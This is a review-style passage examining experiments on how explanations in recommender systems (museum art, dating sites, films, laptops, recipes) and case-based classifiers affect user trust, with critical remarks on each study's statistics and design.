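### Whether the list helped people judge the recommender

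More trust is desirable only if the recommender deserves it. *The effects of transparency on perceived and actual competence of a content-based recommender* (Cramer, Wielinga and colleagues, 2008) reports a second analysis of the Rijksmuseum data, on whether people's opinion of the recommender matched its quality. Opinion and quality were related among people who had used the "why" link and unrelated among people who had no explanation.

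To measure quality, Cramer and colleagues compared the profile of attributes that the recommender had built from each person's ratings with the reasons that person gave in an interview for liking the six works they had chosen. The key measure was recall, the share of a person's stated interests that appear in the profile. If someone mentions Rembrandt, Amsterdam, still lifes, animals and dark colours, and the profile includes only the first three, recall is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. The researchers compared these scores with answers to eight questionnaire items on how competent the system seemed, such as whether its criteria resembled the participant's own.

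Opinions of the system followed its performance, which is close to what Jacovi and colleagues mean by warranted trust. In one respect this is a better result than a simple rise in trust, which could have come from people who were getting bad suggestions. People whose tastes the recommender predicted poorly tended to notice.

This evidence is weak, however, because the analysis covered only 17 people with the link and 22 with no explanation. In a group of 17, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.5 to be significant. Chance can easily put one group above the threshold and the other below it, so a significant correlation in only one group does not establish that the groups differ.

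The interviews could also have created some of the relationship. Participants who had read the attribute lists knew the museum's vocabulary and may have used it to explain their choices. Those who found the lists sensible would be the most likely to repeat them, which would raise their recall scores. They would also rate the system as competent. People without the link had no lists to repeat. A cleaner test would record people's interests before they used the recommender and give some of them a deliberately worse version.

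### Attribute lists when something is at stake

The art experiment compared a list with no list. Kleinerman and colleagues instead tested whether the choice of attributes matters, using a simulated dating site. One of their methods lists the attributes most common among the people a user has messaged, and the other lists those that best predict whom the user messages. They gave 59 single people five suggested matches each, with lists from one method or the other, and asked for ratings on five-point scales.

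The people who saw the predictive attributes were more satisfied with the suggestions (3.57 versus 3.14) and found the explanations more useful (3.77 versus 3.00), but trust did not differ significantly between the two groups. The trust questions asked whether people trusted the system to find all the profiles that would interest them and to leave out the others. Both groups got their matches from the same algorithm, so a better list of attributes could do little to improve either.

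The predictive list also scored higher on "I understand why the system recommended the profiles it did" (3.97 against 3.41), although the other list, based on the recommender's own message counts, described the system more accurately. People were probably judging whether the reasons fitted their own taste, since they couldn't see the algorithm.

Kleinerman and colleagues then kept the predictive method and tested a longer explanation. The "one-sided" version listed what the user would like about the suggested person, and the longer "reciprocal" version added what that person would like about the user. In the first of two experiments, 59 people only rated the suggestions. In the second, 67 new participants could send messages and were paid according to their score. They gained three to four points for a positive reply and lost three for a rejection.

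| Measure | Nothing at stake: one-sided | Nothing at stake: reciprocal | Pay at stake: one-sided | Pay at stake: reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (mean, 1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.22 | 2.93 | 3.38 |
| Relevance of suggestions (mean, 1 to 5) | 3.76 | 3.34 | – | – |
| Messages sent, out of 5 (mean) | – | – | 2.83 | 3.49 |

When nothing was at stake, people trusted the system more if it gave only the usual list, but when pay was at stake, they trusted it more and sent more messages if it also gave the other person's side. The second trust result is weaker than the first. Kleinerman and colleagues report it as significant, but the published means and standard deviations give a t-value of about 1.7, which is significant at the 5% level in a one-tailed test but not in the two-tailed test they used for the first experiment. The difference in messages sent is more robust.

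The reversal makes sense because, in the paid experiment, the chance of a positive reply depended on the other person's preferences, and participants knew this. An explanation that covered those preferences helped them predict whether a message would get a positive reply. When participants were only rating profiles, the same information was of no use, and some said afterwards that it made them uncomfortable. Both explanations include the attributes that a user likes in someone else, but an explanation that lists only those attributes leaves out the risk of rejection.

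The researchers repeated the comparison on a real dating application with 161 active users. For privacy reasons, the reciprocal version in this experiment didn't list the other person's preferences, and only added that the user fitted them and would probably get a reply. People who got this version messaged 53% of the suggested users whose profiles they opened, against 36% for the one-sided version. The difference was significant for women (38% against 24%) but not for men (64% against 55%). The researchers couldn't question the application's users, so they measured acceptance but not trust.

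None of these experiments included a group that saw no explanation, so they can show that one list builds more trust than another under certain conditions, but not that listing shared attributes builds trust.

### Liking an explanation and judging an item

Several well-known studies of attribute explanations measured whether people liked the explanations or made better decisions with them, but did not measure trust. Liking and decision quality can also conflict.

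Tintarev and Masthoff expected personalised explanations to do better on both counts. In their experiments, people said which attributes mattered to them and named their favourites, then read short explanations of films or cameras. The plain version gave facts about the item, such as a film's genre and director, without regard to the reader's taste. The personalised version covered the attributes that mattered most to the reader and, for films, whether they liked the genre. A third version gave a general indication of quality, such as whether a film was in a well-known top 100.

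The researchers selected items at random instead of using real recommendations, because they wanted to know whether explanations also help people recognise things they won't like. Participants rated how much they expected to like each item on a seven-point scale, then rated it again after reading reviews on Amazon. The table gives the average absolute difference between the two ratings, so smaller is better.

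| Experiment | People in all groups | Gap: plain | Gap: personalised | Rating of explanation: plain | Rating of explanation: personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, first | 46 | 1.14 | 1.40 | 2.50 | 3.09 |
| Films, second | 33 | 0.96 | 1.33 | 2.72 | 3.31 |
| Cameras | 47 | 1.14 | 1.88 | 2.38 | 3.27 |

In every experiment, people rated the personalised explanations higher than the plain ones, significantly so in the first film experiment and the camera experiment. But their predictions were less accurate with the personalised explanations each time, significantly so for cameras. With the plain explanation of a camera, nearly 45% of predictions exactly matched the later rating. The average ratings for both kinds of explanation were always below the middle of the scale.

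Participants could also say that they had no opinion yet. For cameras, they did so 16.7% of the time with plain explanations and 1.6% of the time with personalised ones. The personalised explanations made people more willing to make a prediction, but those predictions were less accurate on average. This complicates the comparison a little, because the average for plain explanations leaves out people who were too unsure to answer. In the second film experiment, though, personalised explanations left more people without an opinion (15.2% against 4.3%), and the predictions participants made with them were still no better.

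Tintarev and Masthoff explain the film result by saying that a favourite actor is a poor guide, since the same actor gives good and bad performances. For cameras, the plain version always gave the type, brand and price, which may be more informative than the facts individual buyers ask about. If so, the attributes people say they care about, which are natural candidates for a personalised list, aren't always the ones that help them most.

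In a fourth experiment, 48 people watched short films, because reading reviews is an imperfect substitute for using a camera or watching a film, and Amazon's reviews lean towards praise. When they knew only a film's title, they declined to predict their rating of it 35.6% of the time. After an explanation of any kind, this fell to 15.9%, so even a sentence or two helped people form an opinion. Tintarev and Masthoff conclude from all four experiments that personalisation made decisions worse, though it may have made users more satisfied.

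The measure of decision quality comes from Bilgic and Mooney (2005), who used it to test explanations for the book recommender LIBRA. Their participants read online reviews instead of the book itself. Bilgic and Mooney found that a bar chart of other readers' ratings, which are mostly favourable, tends to make people overestimate a book. This result is about promotion and good decisions, and doesn't show whether readers trusted LIBRA.

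Tintarev and Masthoff tried a similar chart for cameras and did not find the same overestimation. Several participants were suspicious of charts with no bad reviews, and one wrote that "there has to be some opposers." They took the charts more seriously when opinion was divided.

Other users seem to prefer explanations that list only good points. In *Tell Me the Good Stuff*, Ahmad, Hellgren and Said (2025) showed 129 people explanations of popular films that listed either only good points or both good and bad points. The explanations described the films' attributes and did not consider personal taste. People rated the purely positive ones higher for trust, transparency, effectiveness and satisfaction.

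These ratings measure how effective an explanation seems and don't account for what people later thought of the film. A list of shared attributes is also one-sided, because it leaves out whatever counted against the item. Ahmad and colleagues' result suggests that this omission could raise trust scores, and trust gained that way would be hard to call warranted.

The same limit applies to *Tagsplanations* (Vig, Sen and Riedl, 2009), an influential study of tags, the short labels such as "quirky" that users of a film site attach to films. Its explanations list a film's tags, how strongly each tag applies, and how much the user seems to like that tag. The user's liking for a tag comes from their ratings of films with that tag, and the tag's strength comes from other people's ratings. For example, if users who like "action" tend to rate *Die Hard* highly, then "action" counts as highly relevant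 to *Die Hard*.

Participants compared four versions of the display, which differed in content and sort order. According to Vig's summary of the study, over 80% of those who judged the best version agreed that it helped them understand the suggestion, decide whether they would like the film and see whether it suited their mood. Over 80% also agreed that the explanations were good for films they had already seen. Participants preferred subjective tags such as "funny" or "poignant" to factual ones.

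These high figures measure how helpful people found the explanations. The study did not ask about trust in the recommender and had no version without an explanation. The preference for subjective tags fits the complaints of the museum visitors, whose reasons for liking a painting were often missing from the experts' labels.

### Explanations written by language models

Older recommenders insert attributes into a fixed sentence, while a language model can write a paragraph that connects a new film to several the user has seen, with details of plot and character. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha, 2025) reports one of the largest experiments on such text, with 759 people in the United States.

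Participants marked which films they had seen from a list of popular titles. The language model GPT-4 Turbo supplied the recommendations and the explanations. One group got no explanation, another got a generic paragraph about the recommended film, and a third got a paragraph of similar length that related the film to ones they had seen. The third version combines the two older formats, since it names films the participant has seen and describes what the recommended film has in common with them.

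People who read the personal version said they were more willing to watch the film. They also gave higher scores for what Feng and colleagues call cognitive needs, an average of three questions about whether the text helps the reader trust the recommendation, transparency, and the chance to give feedback. A higher average doesn't establish that trust rose, because the other two answers could account for it. The trust question is also about one recommendation, whereas the Rijksmuseum questionnaire was mostly about the system.

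Follow-up interviews with 30 people provide more direct evidence on trust. References to films they had seen made them trust a recommendation more, provided the genre and kind of story suited their taste. Mentioning more past films generally helped, but very detailed explanations could feel redundant. People who already used or trusted such systems more gained the most from the personal version, so the explanations may have strengthened existing trust more than they won over sceptics.

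The design also shows that such a paragraph can be written with little information about its reader. Participants marked the films they had seen, not the ones they had liked, so someone could read that a new film would appeal to them because it was similar to one they hated. The researchers' prompt asked the model to highlight how the film "directly appeals to" the person's viewing history, so the model's task was to persuade. Nothing in the set-up ensured that the explanation matched the model's reasons for choosing the film.

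Feng and colleagues measured whether people intended to watch, not whether they did, and Halimeh and colleagues' experiment shows that better evaluations don't always change what people choose.

Feng and colleagues summarise three other studies that help separate the possible causes of a higher trust rating. Lubos and colleagues (2024) compared a language model's explanations with fixed templates in a study of 97 people. Participants rated the model's explanations higher for trust and satisfaction, which Feng and colleagues attribute to their fluency and richer context. Fluency is a doubtful reason to trust a recommender, because a model can write just as fluently about a bad suggestion.

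Silva and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people how effective and persuasive they found ChatGPT's generic and personalised explanations for film recommendations. People liked both kinds, but personalisation made explanations seem more effective when the recommendation was less relevant. If that holds more widely, referring to a user's past choices helps the least relevant recommendations most.

In the third study, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested a fitness plan recommender on 341 people. Users trusted the recommendations less when they learned from an explanation that these were based on their friends' social media activity, which raised concerns about privacy and identity. They preferred recommendations based on their own behaviour.

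## Experiments that test comparison in recommenders

In the best-known experiment on comparison in recommenders, from 2006, shoppers preferred an interface that grouped products by their trade-offs to one that listed them in order with a note beside each. The notes also made comparisons, so this result doesn't show that shoppers preferred comparisons to other explanations. In a 2024 experiment with recipes, people rated comparisons slightly lower than simpler explanations. Neither experiment asked people directly whether they trusted the recommender.

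### Grouping products by gains and losses

In *Trust Building with Explanation Interfaces* (2006), Pu and Chen note that shoppers rarely state all their preferences at first. A ranked list based on the few they do state may contain ten similar laptops that are all unsuitable for the same reason. Pu and Chen's interface shows one product at the top and sorts the rest into up to four categories, each with a title such as "these notebooks have a lower price and faster processor speed, but heavier weight".

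To build the categories, the program first lists how each product is better or worse than the top candidate. A laptop that is cheaper and has a larger screen, but is heavier and has a slower processor, becomes (price ↑, screen ↑, weight ↓, speed ↓), where ↑ means better and ↓ means worse. The program then uses Apriori, an algorithm best known for finding goods that shoppers often buy together, to find combinations of up to three of these differences that recur across the catalogue. Each combination is a possible category, and a laptop can belong to several.

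This produces far too many categories, so the program drops the dominated ones. One title dominates another if it contains all the other's arrows and more, or if it covers the same attributes, is at least as good on each and is better on at least one. For example, "cheaper and faster but heavier" eliminates "cheaper but slower and heavier". The arrows don't show the size of a difference, so this rule could discard a category of laptops that are slower but cost half as much.

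To choose among the remaining categories, the program calculates an "exchange rate" for each product. It expresses each gain or loss as a share of that attribute's range in the catalogue, multiplies it by the attribute's importance and adds up the results. Suppose laptop prices span 1,000 dollars, weights span 2 kilograms, and both attributes have an importance of 1. A laptop that is 300 dollars cheaper and 0.2 kilograms heavier than the top candidate scores 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Much the same subtraction explains why one heist film ranks above another, but here the shopper sees which attributes made the difference.

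The program first shows the category whose products have the highest average exchange rate. For each later choice, it multiplies each remaining category's average by a measure of how much that category differs from those already chosen. For example, if the titles of a new category and an old one have three arrows each and share one, and a quarter of the new category's products also appear in the old one, the measure is (1 − 1/3) × (1 − 1/4) = 0.5.

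### What the shoppers compared

Pu and Chen tested the two interfaces on 72 volunteers, most of them in their twenties. Each person used one interface to choose a digital camera and the other to choose a laptop, and the researchers varied the order and which product went with which interface. Each catalogue had 25 products with invented manufacturers, so that brands wouldn't influence the choice. After using each interface, participants answered six questions on a five-point scale.

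| Measure | Trade-off categories | Ranked list with "why" notes | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived competence (mean, 1 to 5) | 3.31 | 2.75 | < .001 |
| Intention to return (mean, 1 to 5) | 3.27 | 2.67 | < .001 |
| Perceived effort (mean, 1 to 5, lower is better) | 2.54 | 3.10 | < .001 |
| Time to choose a product (mean, minutes) | 2.62 | 2.60 | .45 |

People felt that the categories saved them effort, but they took just as long to choose. Their ratings of the two interfaces differed by about half a point on each measure, and with 72 people using both, these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

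The cause of these effects is less clear. The "why" notes in the ranked list explained how each product compared with the most popular one, which was also the top candidate in the other interface. The list also used the same exchange rates to order the products. Both interfaces therefore explained how products differed, and neither mentioned anything the shopper had liked before. The categories organised these comparisons, so a shopper could read four titles instead of opening up to 24 separate notes. Several participants said that the grouping helped them find a suitable product. The experiment is good evidence for organising comparisons well, but it can't show that comparing products works better than explaining how they resemble a shopper's past choices.

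Pu and Chen also inferred trust instead of asking about it. In their model, trust comes from a system's perceived competence, reputation, integrity and goodwill, and leads people to return, buy and put in less effort. They measured competence with two statements, about feeling comfortable with the interface and comparing products efficiently. Someone could agree with both because the page was well laid out. The recommender gave people little to trust or distrust, since the top candidate was the most popular product on a shopping website, and only about one person in ten chose it.

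An earlier survey of 53 people by the same researchers suggests that the right amount of detail depends on the product. Respondents wanted a short sentence for films and books, and a fuller explanation for cars and houses. They were also more inclined to return to a recommender they considered competent, but not necessarily to buy from it, because they still wanted to check prices elsewhere.

### Trade-offs drawn from reviews

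A camera's specification gives its weight but not whether owners find it too heavy. Chen and Wang (2017), in *Explaining Recommendations Based on Feature Sentiments in Product Reviews*, added reviewers' opinions to the trade-off categories. Their program finds nouns that reviewers use often, matches them to attributes ("resolution" counts towards "effective pixels") and gives each adjective within three words of those nouns a score from 1 to 5. A category title can then include better opinions of the cameras' weight alongside a better zoom and a worse price.

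Chen and Wang compared this system with the older version, which used specifications only, and asked participants to rate the statement "The system can be trusted" from 1 to 5. In one experiment, 42 people used the old system and then the new one for the same kind of product, and mean trust was 3.93 for the old system and 4.07 for the new one. In the other, 52 people used the systems in varying order for different products, and the scores were 3.69 and 3.87 (p = .0598). Chen and Wang conclude that opinions from reviews improve trust, which is a generous reading because neither difference reached the usual threshold for significance.

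Other benefits are better supported. In the second experiment, people found the new system's information more useful (4.29 against 3.90) and better understood why the products appeared (4.04 against 3.69). About four in five people in each experiment preferred the new system overall. After using the new system in the first experiment, 20 of the 42 people changed their minds about which product to buy. The only evidence for Chen and Wang's claim that these were better choices is that people preferred the second choice after being told to reconsider the first.

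Both systems organised products by trade-offs, so these experiments test what to include in a comparison but not whether to make one. The reviews could have helped in any format. One participant attributed their trust to reviewers having used the device.

Trade-off titles usually include a drawback, which could lower trust. In the film experiment by Ahmad and colleagues, people gave lower trust ratings to explanations that included bad points. The researchers limit their advice to low-stakes entertainment, and warn that people's familiarity with the films and the position of the bad points may have affected the ratings. A laptop buyer has more to lose from a hidden drawback than a film viewer. Chen, Yan and Wang (2019), in *User evaluations on sentiment-based recommendation explanations*, also note that explanations can serve different purposes for different kinds of product.

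### Distinguishing features and rejected recipes

An explanation can also depend on a comparison without mentioning one. In *User-centric Explanation Strategies for Interactive Recommenders*, Buzcu, Kuru and Aydoğan (2024) group items with similar attributes into clusters. For each cluster, they train a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to tell the cluster's items from all the others. They use the attribute that helps most with this task as the explanation, as in "This movie was recommended because you liked horror movies."

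That reads like an ordinary shared-attribute explanation, but the program chose "horror" because it separates this group of films from the rest of the catalogue. It would be unlikely to choose "in English" where most films are in English. This solves the problem of uninformative attributes only between clusters, because two horror films in the same cluster would still get the same explanation, whichever ranked higher.

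The same method has an explicitly contrastive version. The program finds the item in another cluster that is most similar to the suggested one, compares the two attribute by attribute, and gives the reasons for the suggestion and against the alternative.

In *Evaluation of the User-centric Explanation Strategies for Interactive Recommenders* (2024), Buzcu, Kuru and colleagues tested both versions, along with several others, on 80 people, most of them students. Each person saw three recipes, chosen by three different recommenders. Every recipe came with three explanations, one of which compared it with a recipe the system had not suggested. Participants rated how effective and convincing each explanation was.

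Participants rated the contrastive explanations slightly lower than those based on the recipe's attributes (p = .02) and those based on what earlier users had accepted (p = .02). These results are borderline, because a common correction for three comparisons lowers the significance threshold to about .017. The gap came mainly from one recommender, which ranked recipes by popularity. For the other two recommenders, the contrastive explanations did not differ significantly from the rest.

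A questionnaire at the end helps explain the lower ratings. People found the contrastive explanations less clear than the other types, but the types did not differ significantly in how much they had helped people choose a recipe. The questionnaire included no questions about trust.

The foil recipe may have been part of the problem. An algorithm picked it because it resembled the suggested recipe, regardless of what the participant had expected to see, so the explanation would tell some participants why the system didn't recommend a dish they had never considered making.

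The same problem may occur outside recommenders. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which studied programs that act on beliefs and goals, found that contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones, but people did not consistently prefer them. One explanation about flipping a pancake used throwing it as the foil, and the researchers suspect that participants had not considered throwing likely. Full explanations lowered trust compared with no explanation, perhaps because they were too long or complex. Contrastive explanations may therefore increase trust partly because they are short, an advantage the recipe explanations seem to have lacked.

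Explanations based on similarity also have some direct support. In *Fuzzy synthetic method for evaluating explanations in recommender systems* (2024), explanations that related a suggestion to items people had already consumed got the highest trust and satisfaction ratings of the styles tested. Participants also considered them the most efficient, effective and persuasive, but these impressions did not match the explanations' measured effects, so there is good reason to be careful with the trust ratings too.

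### Explanations that reproduce a ranking

A recommender can also write its explanations so that they make sense when read together, without naming a rival in any of them. In *Comparative Explanations of Recommendations*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) argue that a person who reads the explanations for several hotels should rank the hotels in the same order as the recommender. "The hotel is good" doesn't help because it fits any hotel, and a glowing sentence about the third hotel makes it sound as good as the first. Yang and colleagues expect such a mismatch to damage trust in all the hotels on the list.

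The program uses the hotels a person has already reviewed as reference points. If the recommender predicts a score of 3 for a new hotel and the person gave an earlier one 5, the program searches the new hotel's reviews for a sentence that sounds about two points less enthusiastic than the person's review of the earlier one. It then rewrites that sentence to fit better. Each explanation describes only one hotel, but because the program compares every hotel with the same past reviews, the explanations should still show how the hotels differ.

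Yang and colleagues report that these explanations helped people understand the recommendations and make more informed choices. But their program needs only the recommender's scores, so its explanations, like other post-hoc explanations, could reproduce a ranking perfectly and still give the wrong reasons for it.

### Choosing the films that made a difference

If a recommender says "because you watched these three films", there is a way to check whether they really mattered. Delete them from the user's history, retrain the recommender and see whether it still suggests the same film. Yao, Wang and Li (2022), in *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems*, turn this test into a score:

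counterfactual score = highest predicted score of any other film − predicted score of the suggested film, both after the deletion.

Suppose that after the deletion the suggested film scores 0.70 and its closest rival 0.76. Subtracting the first score from the second gives +0.06, so the suggested film loses the top place. If three different films were deleted, the suggested film might still score 0.80 and its rival 0.75. The result would be −0.05, which means those three films were not enough to account for the suggestion. A higher result means that the named films had more influence on the recommendation, so the result measures one kind of fidelity.

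Yao and colleagues recruited 400 people online and excluded 16. Participants imagined having watched nine popular films. In each of 12 questions, they saw a suggested film with the explanation "We recommend this movie to you because you watched the following movies", which listed three of the nine. They rated how much each explanation increased their trust in the system, among other things.

| How the researchers chose the three films | Trust (mean, 1 to 5) |
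|---|---|
| Highest counterfactual score | 4.29 |
| Most genres in common with the suggestion | 4.00 |
| Most similar to the suggestion in the recommender's latent factors | 3.89 |
| Lowest counterfactual score | 3.66 |

Yao and colleagues found that all the differences from the top row were significant. If these differences hold up, they are encouraging, because people would be trusting explanations more when they better reflect the recommender. A designer could keep the familiar format and change only which films it names.

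But each row of the table comes from a single question. Every question had its own randomly chosen viewing history, and each method supplied only one explanation with its highest score. The experiment had many participants but very few explanations, so the 4.29 could reflect one well-matched set of films. Yao and colleagues also correlated the scores with average trust ratings across all the questions, and found correlations of 0.37 for the counterfactual score and 0.33 for genre overlap. With 12 questions, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant, so these figures can't distinguish the two methods.

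Participants also had no clear way to notice a difference in fidelity. They saw only titles and could not delete films to see how the recommendation changed. The influential films may just have looked like better reasons. Genre overlap had the stronger correlation with ratings of transparency, and many participants wrote that matching genres made the system easy to understand.

None of these explanations was contrastive for the reader. The deletion test compares the suggested film with a rival film, but the explanation does not mention the rival.

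### Why one film ranks above another

*Why This, Not That?*, by Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues, presents a method for explaining why one item is ranked above another specific item. The method looks for the smallest set of items in the user's history whose removal would reverse the order. In an example with an invented user, *Alien* ranked above *Braveheart* until the researchers removed *Halloween*, *Forbidden Planet* and *Brazil* from the user's history. The explanation would be that *Braveheart* would have ranked higher if the user had not liked those three films.

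A user with 95 films in their history has too many subsets to test, so the researchers train a neural network to predict which films matter. In their most successful version, the network estimates how much each past film supports T and how much it supports C, both from 0 to 1, then multiplies the first number by one minus the second. A film that supports T at 0.9 and C at 0.2 gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, while one that supports both at 0.9 gets 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, because removing it would reduce support for both candidates.

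The program then removes the highest-scoring films in steps of 10% of the history until the order reverses. It can miss a smaller set that would also reverse the order, since it tests only the sets that the network's ranking produces. In the tests, T was always the top suggestion and C was a random item from the next nine. The table shows the results for the most successful version with two recommenders, one based on latent factors and one on a neural network.

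| Data | Latent factors: users with a reversal | Latent factors: items removed (mean) | Neural network: users with a reversal | Neural network: items removed (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films (MovieLens) | 80% | 24 | 92% | 21 |
| Music (Yahoo) | 81% | 7 | 83% | 9 |
| Images (Pinterest) | 77% | 9 | 78% | 12 |

With the latent-factor recommender, an earlier method that looks only for reasons behind T reversed the recommendation for 72% of film viewers and had to remove 33 films on average. Including the rival therefore gives better answers. But 24 films is about a quarter of a typical history, and few people would read a list that long. The researchers suggest summarising the list, as in "If you had not watched 25 Marvel action films", but they have not built this yet.

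Many of the removed films are very popular. An explanation that depends on the user never having seen *Titanic* or *Star Wars* may be true but seem pointless. When the researchers barred the most popular 15% of items from explanations, the share of the latent-factor recommender's users with reversals fell from 81% to 56% for films and from 87% to 24% for music. Some pairs may have no personal explanation. For example, a recommender trained on mainstream American tastes might rank *Barbie* above an Iranian art film for almost anyone, whatever they had watched.

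*Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations* (Černý, Němeček and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem of unlikely alternatives. If a user gave *Pulp Fiction* four stars, "you would not have seen *Kill Bill* if you had given it three" is easier to accept than the same sentence with one star. Their program looks for a small change to the user's history that removes an item from the top five or ten, and favours changes that leave the history looking like a real user's. For Amazon book reviews, it needed to remove only slightly more than one book on average. The task and the recommender differ from those in reversing a chosen pair, but the result suggests that counterfactual explanations can be short.

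Černý and colleagues' results also show why one item's score alone can't explain a ranking. In some tests, they required a change only to lower the item's score below the original score of the item in fifth or tenth place. About 30% of the items stayed in the top five or ten anyway, because the change also lowered their competitors' scores.

Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues have not tested their explanations on users. They plan to study whether people can understand the explanations and act on them, and whether the explanations answer questions real users would ask. They do not list trust as an outcome.

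## What changes when the output is a class label

Every explanation format used in recommenders has a counterpart for classifiers, and some of these date from the 1990s. But the conditions that make the formats useful are harder to meet with classifiers. A film viewer recognises the film named in an explanation and can judge the suggestion by watching it. A loan applicant knows nothing about the earlier applicant whose case resembles theirs, and a refusal can be wrong even if everyone involved finds the explanation convincing.

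### From liked films to past applications

A designer adapts a recommender's explanation format to a classifier by substituting training cases, which are past cases with known labels, for the films a user has rated.

| In a film recommender | In a loan classifier |
|---|---|
| Films the user has rated | Past applications, each labelled "approved" or "refused" |
| The liked film most similar to the suggestion | The most similar past application with the same label |
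| Attributes shared with liked films | Attributes shared with that application, or the attributes that most influenced the label |
| A rival film that ranked lower | The other label, or the most similar application that received it |

The third row has two counterparts because a recommender usually lists attributes that the liked films share and that also raise the suggested film's score. In a classifier, the shared attributes and the influential ones can be quite different.

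The closest match is between an item-based recommender and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case by a vote among the most similar past cases. Bridge and Cummins (2005), in *Knowledge Lite Explanation Oriented Retrieval*, measure similarity much as the holiday recommender Top Case does, with a weighted sum of matches divided by the total weight. For a numeric attribute such as income, the match is 1 minus the difference between the two values divided by the attribute's range. If incomes in the archive span 100,000, the match between incomes of 40,000 and 50,000 is 0.9. Each neighbour's vote is weighted by its similarity, so two neighbours labelled "refused" with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 outvote one labelled "approved" at 0.7, by 1.7 to 0.7. An item-based recommender does nearly the same calculation with ratings in place of labels.

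Some recommenders, such as Mooney and Roy's LIBRA, are classifiers, so their explanation formats already apply to classifiers. *Recommendation as Classification* (Basu, Hirsh and Cohen, 1998) treats the two tasks as one. *Recommender Systems Using Linear Classifiers* (Zhang and Iyengar) models whether a customer will accept a recommendation as a choice between two labels, then ranks the options by how likely the customer is to accept them. But the label in such systems means "this user will like it", so the user still decides whether it was right. Zhang and Iyengar also found that some linear models that sort texts by topic very well are poor at recommending.

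### Shared attributes that count against the label

Suppose a bank's classifier adds 2 points for sufficient income, 1 for steady employment and 1 for owning a home, and subtracts 3 for a missed payment. The bank approves anyone with 2 points or more. An applicant with all four attributes scores 2 + 1 + 1 − 3 = 1, so the bank refuses the loan.

The most similar refusal in the archive has the same four attributes as the applicant. A shared-attribute explanation would read: "Refused: sufficient income, steady employment, home owner and a missed payment, like an earlier refusal." The explanation is accurate, but three of the four attributes count towards approval, so the applicant might wrongly conclude that owning a home counted against them.

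According to Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, McSherry argued in 2003 that simply showing the attributes of a similar case can mislead, because some of them may be evidence against the prediction. A film recommender avoids this problem by listing only the attributes that raise a film's score, and classifiers need a similar filter. McSherry's program ProCon therefore marks each attribute as for or against the prediction. It learns these directions from the whole dataset with a simple model that treats attributes as independent, so it can miss cases in which one attribute changes whether another supports the prediction.

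With a filter, the bank's explanation becomes "a missed payment, like earlier refusals". The contrastive version is "refused because of the missed payment, without which the score would be 4". Both mention the missed payment, so for this applicant the filter matters more than the choice of format.

The two formats differ more for a second applicant, who has steady employment and a missed payment but no home and too little income. The filtered list again contains only "a missed payment". Without the missed payment, however, the applicant's score would rise only from −2 to 1, and the applicant would still be refused. A contrastive explanation would have to add a second change, such as a higher income.

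*Symbolic Explanation of Similarities in Case-Based Reasoning* (Armengol and Plaza, 2006) applies the shared-attribute format directly to classification. Its program predicts whether a chemical causes cancer in rodents. The program retrieves the most similar compounds and lists everything the new compound shares with all of them, everything it shares with the carcinogenic ones, and everything it shares with the non-carcinogenic ones.

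For the drug furosemide, the program retrieved three compounds that cause cancer in male rats and two that don't. Furosemide and the three carcinogenic compounds all have an amine group next to a group containing oxygen, while no amine is listed for the other two. Armengol and Plaza suggest the amine may be a key factor, and found some support for this in the literature.

But 2,4-dimethoxyaniline, one of the two harmless compounds, also has an amine next to an oxygen group. The amine is missing from the list only because the other harmless compound lacks it. Armengol and Plaza acknowledge that a description of one class can also fit members of the other, because their program builds each list without using counterexamples. They accept this because a list of only the distinguishing attributes would leave out much of what the compounds share.

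### Explaining a classifier with past cases

The best argument for transfer is that people already reason from precedents. Bridge and Cummins imagine a friend in a bar who says you are too drunk to drive and compares you with someone recently convicted of drunk driving. Lawyers also argue from past cases. In *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, Prakken and Ratsma adapt lawyers' methods to classifiers, with loans as one possible use. Systems that use case-based reasoning, the approach behind McSherry's holiday recommender, have long explained their classifications by showing the cases they retrieved. In *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation* (2003), Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey noted that there had been less research on whether this works than one might expect.

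A less similar case can be more convincing than the most similar one. If someone of your weight drank less than you and was still over the legal limit for driving, you have good reason to think you are too. Someone who was over the limit after drinking slightly more than you is weaker evidence, even if the two cases are equally similar to yours. In one early test, an expert preferred the borderline case to the nearest one eight times out of nine.

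Prakken and Ratsma use a strict version of this argument. A precedent settles a new case if every relevant difference makes the new case at least as strong for the same outcome. If the bank has refused an applicant with all four attributes, it must also refuse anyone who has a missed payment and fewer of the other three. The rule requires that each attribute always favour the same side, which seems reasonable for missed payments but less so for, say, age.

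At least one technique for explaining classifiers came from recommender systems. Bridge and Cummins report that Doyle and colleagues took the idea for their method of choosing borderline cases from shopping systems that treat a price below the one requested as better than a price above it. The technique was a way to choose cases, and it came with no evidence about trust.

A nearest-neighbour classifier bases its label on the neighbours, but few classifiers work this way today. In *The Case Against Case-Based Explanation*, Dodge (2022) argues against using past cases to explain any other kind. Dodge and colleagues had built explanations of predicted reoffending that reported what happened to people with identical attributes. For 16% of the test cases, the explanation contradicted the prediction it was meant to support, because fewer than half of those people had the predicted outcome.

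*How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) describes a partial remedy. A neural network makes the prediction, and a separate nearest-neighbour search finds past cases to explain it, weighting each attribute to reflect what the network has learned. One way to weight an attribute is to set it to zero in every training case and measure the average change in the network's output. Attributes with larger effects then count more in the search.

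A South Korean group built the first of these paired systems around 1999. Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 search results and found only 34 papers that described a true pair. *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023) combined similar cases with marks on the important features. Some film recommenders do much the same when they name a film the user liked and the attributes it shares with the suggestion.

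Replying to Dodge in *Case-Based Explanation*, Leake (2022) separates trust in an answer from trust in a system. A good precedent can support an answer no matter how the program found the precedent, if similar problems in that field tend to have similar solutions. But the precedent supports trust in the system only if the program chose it by the factors that the system used.

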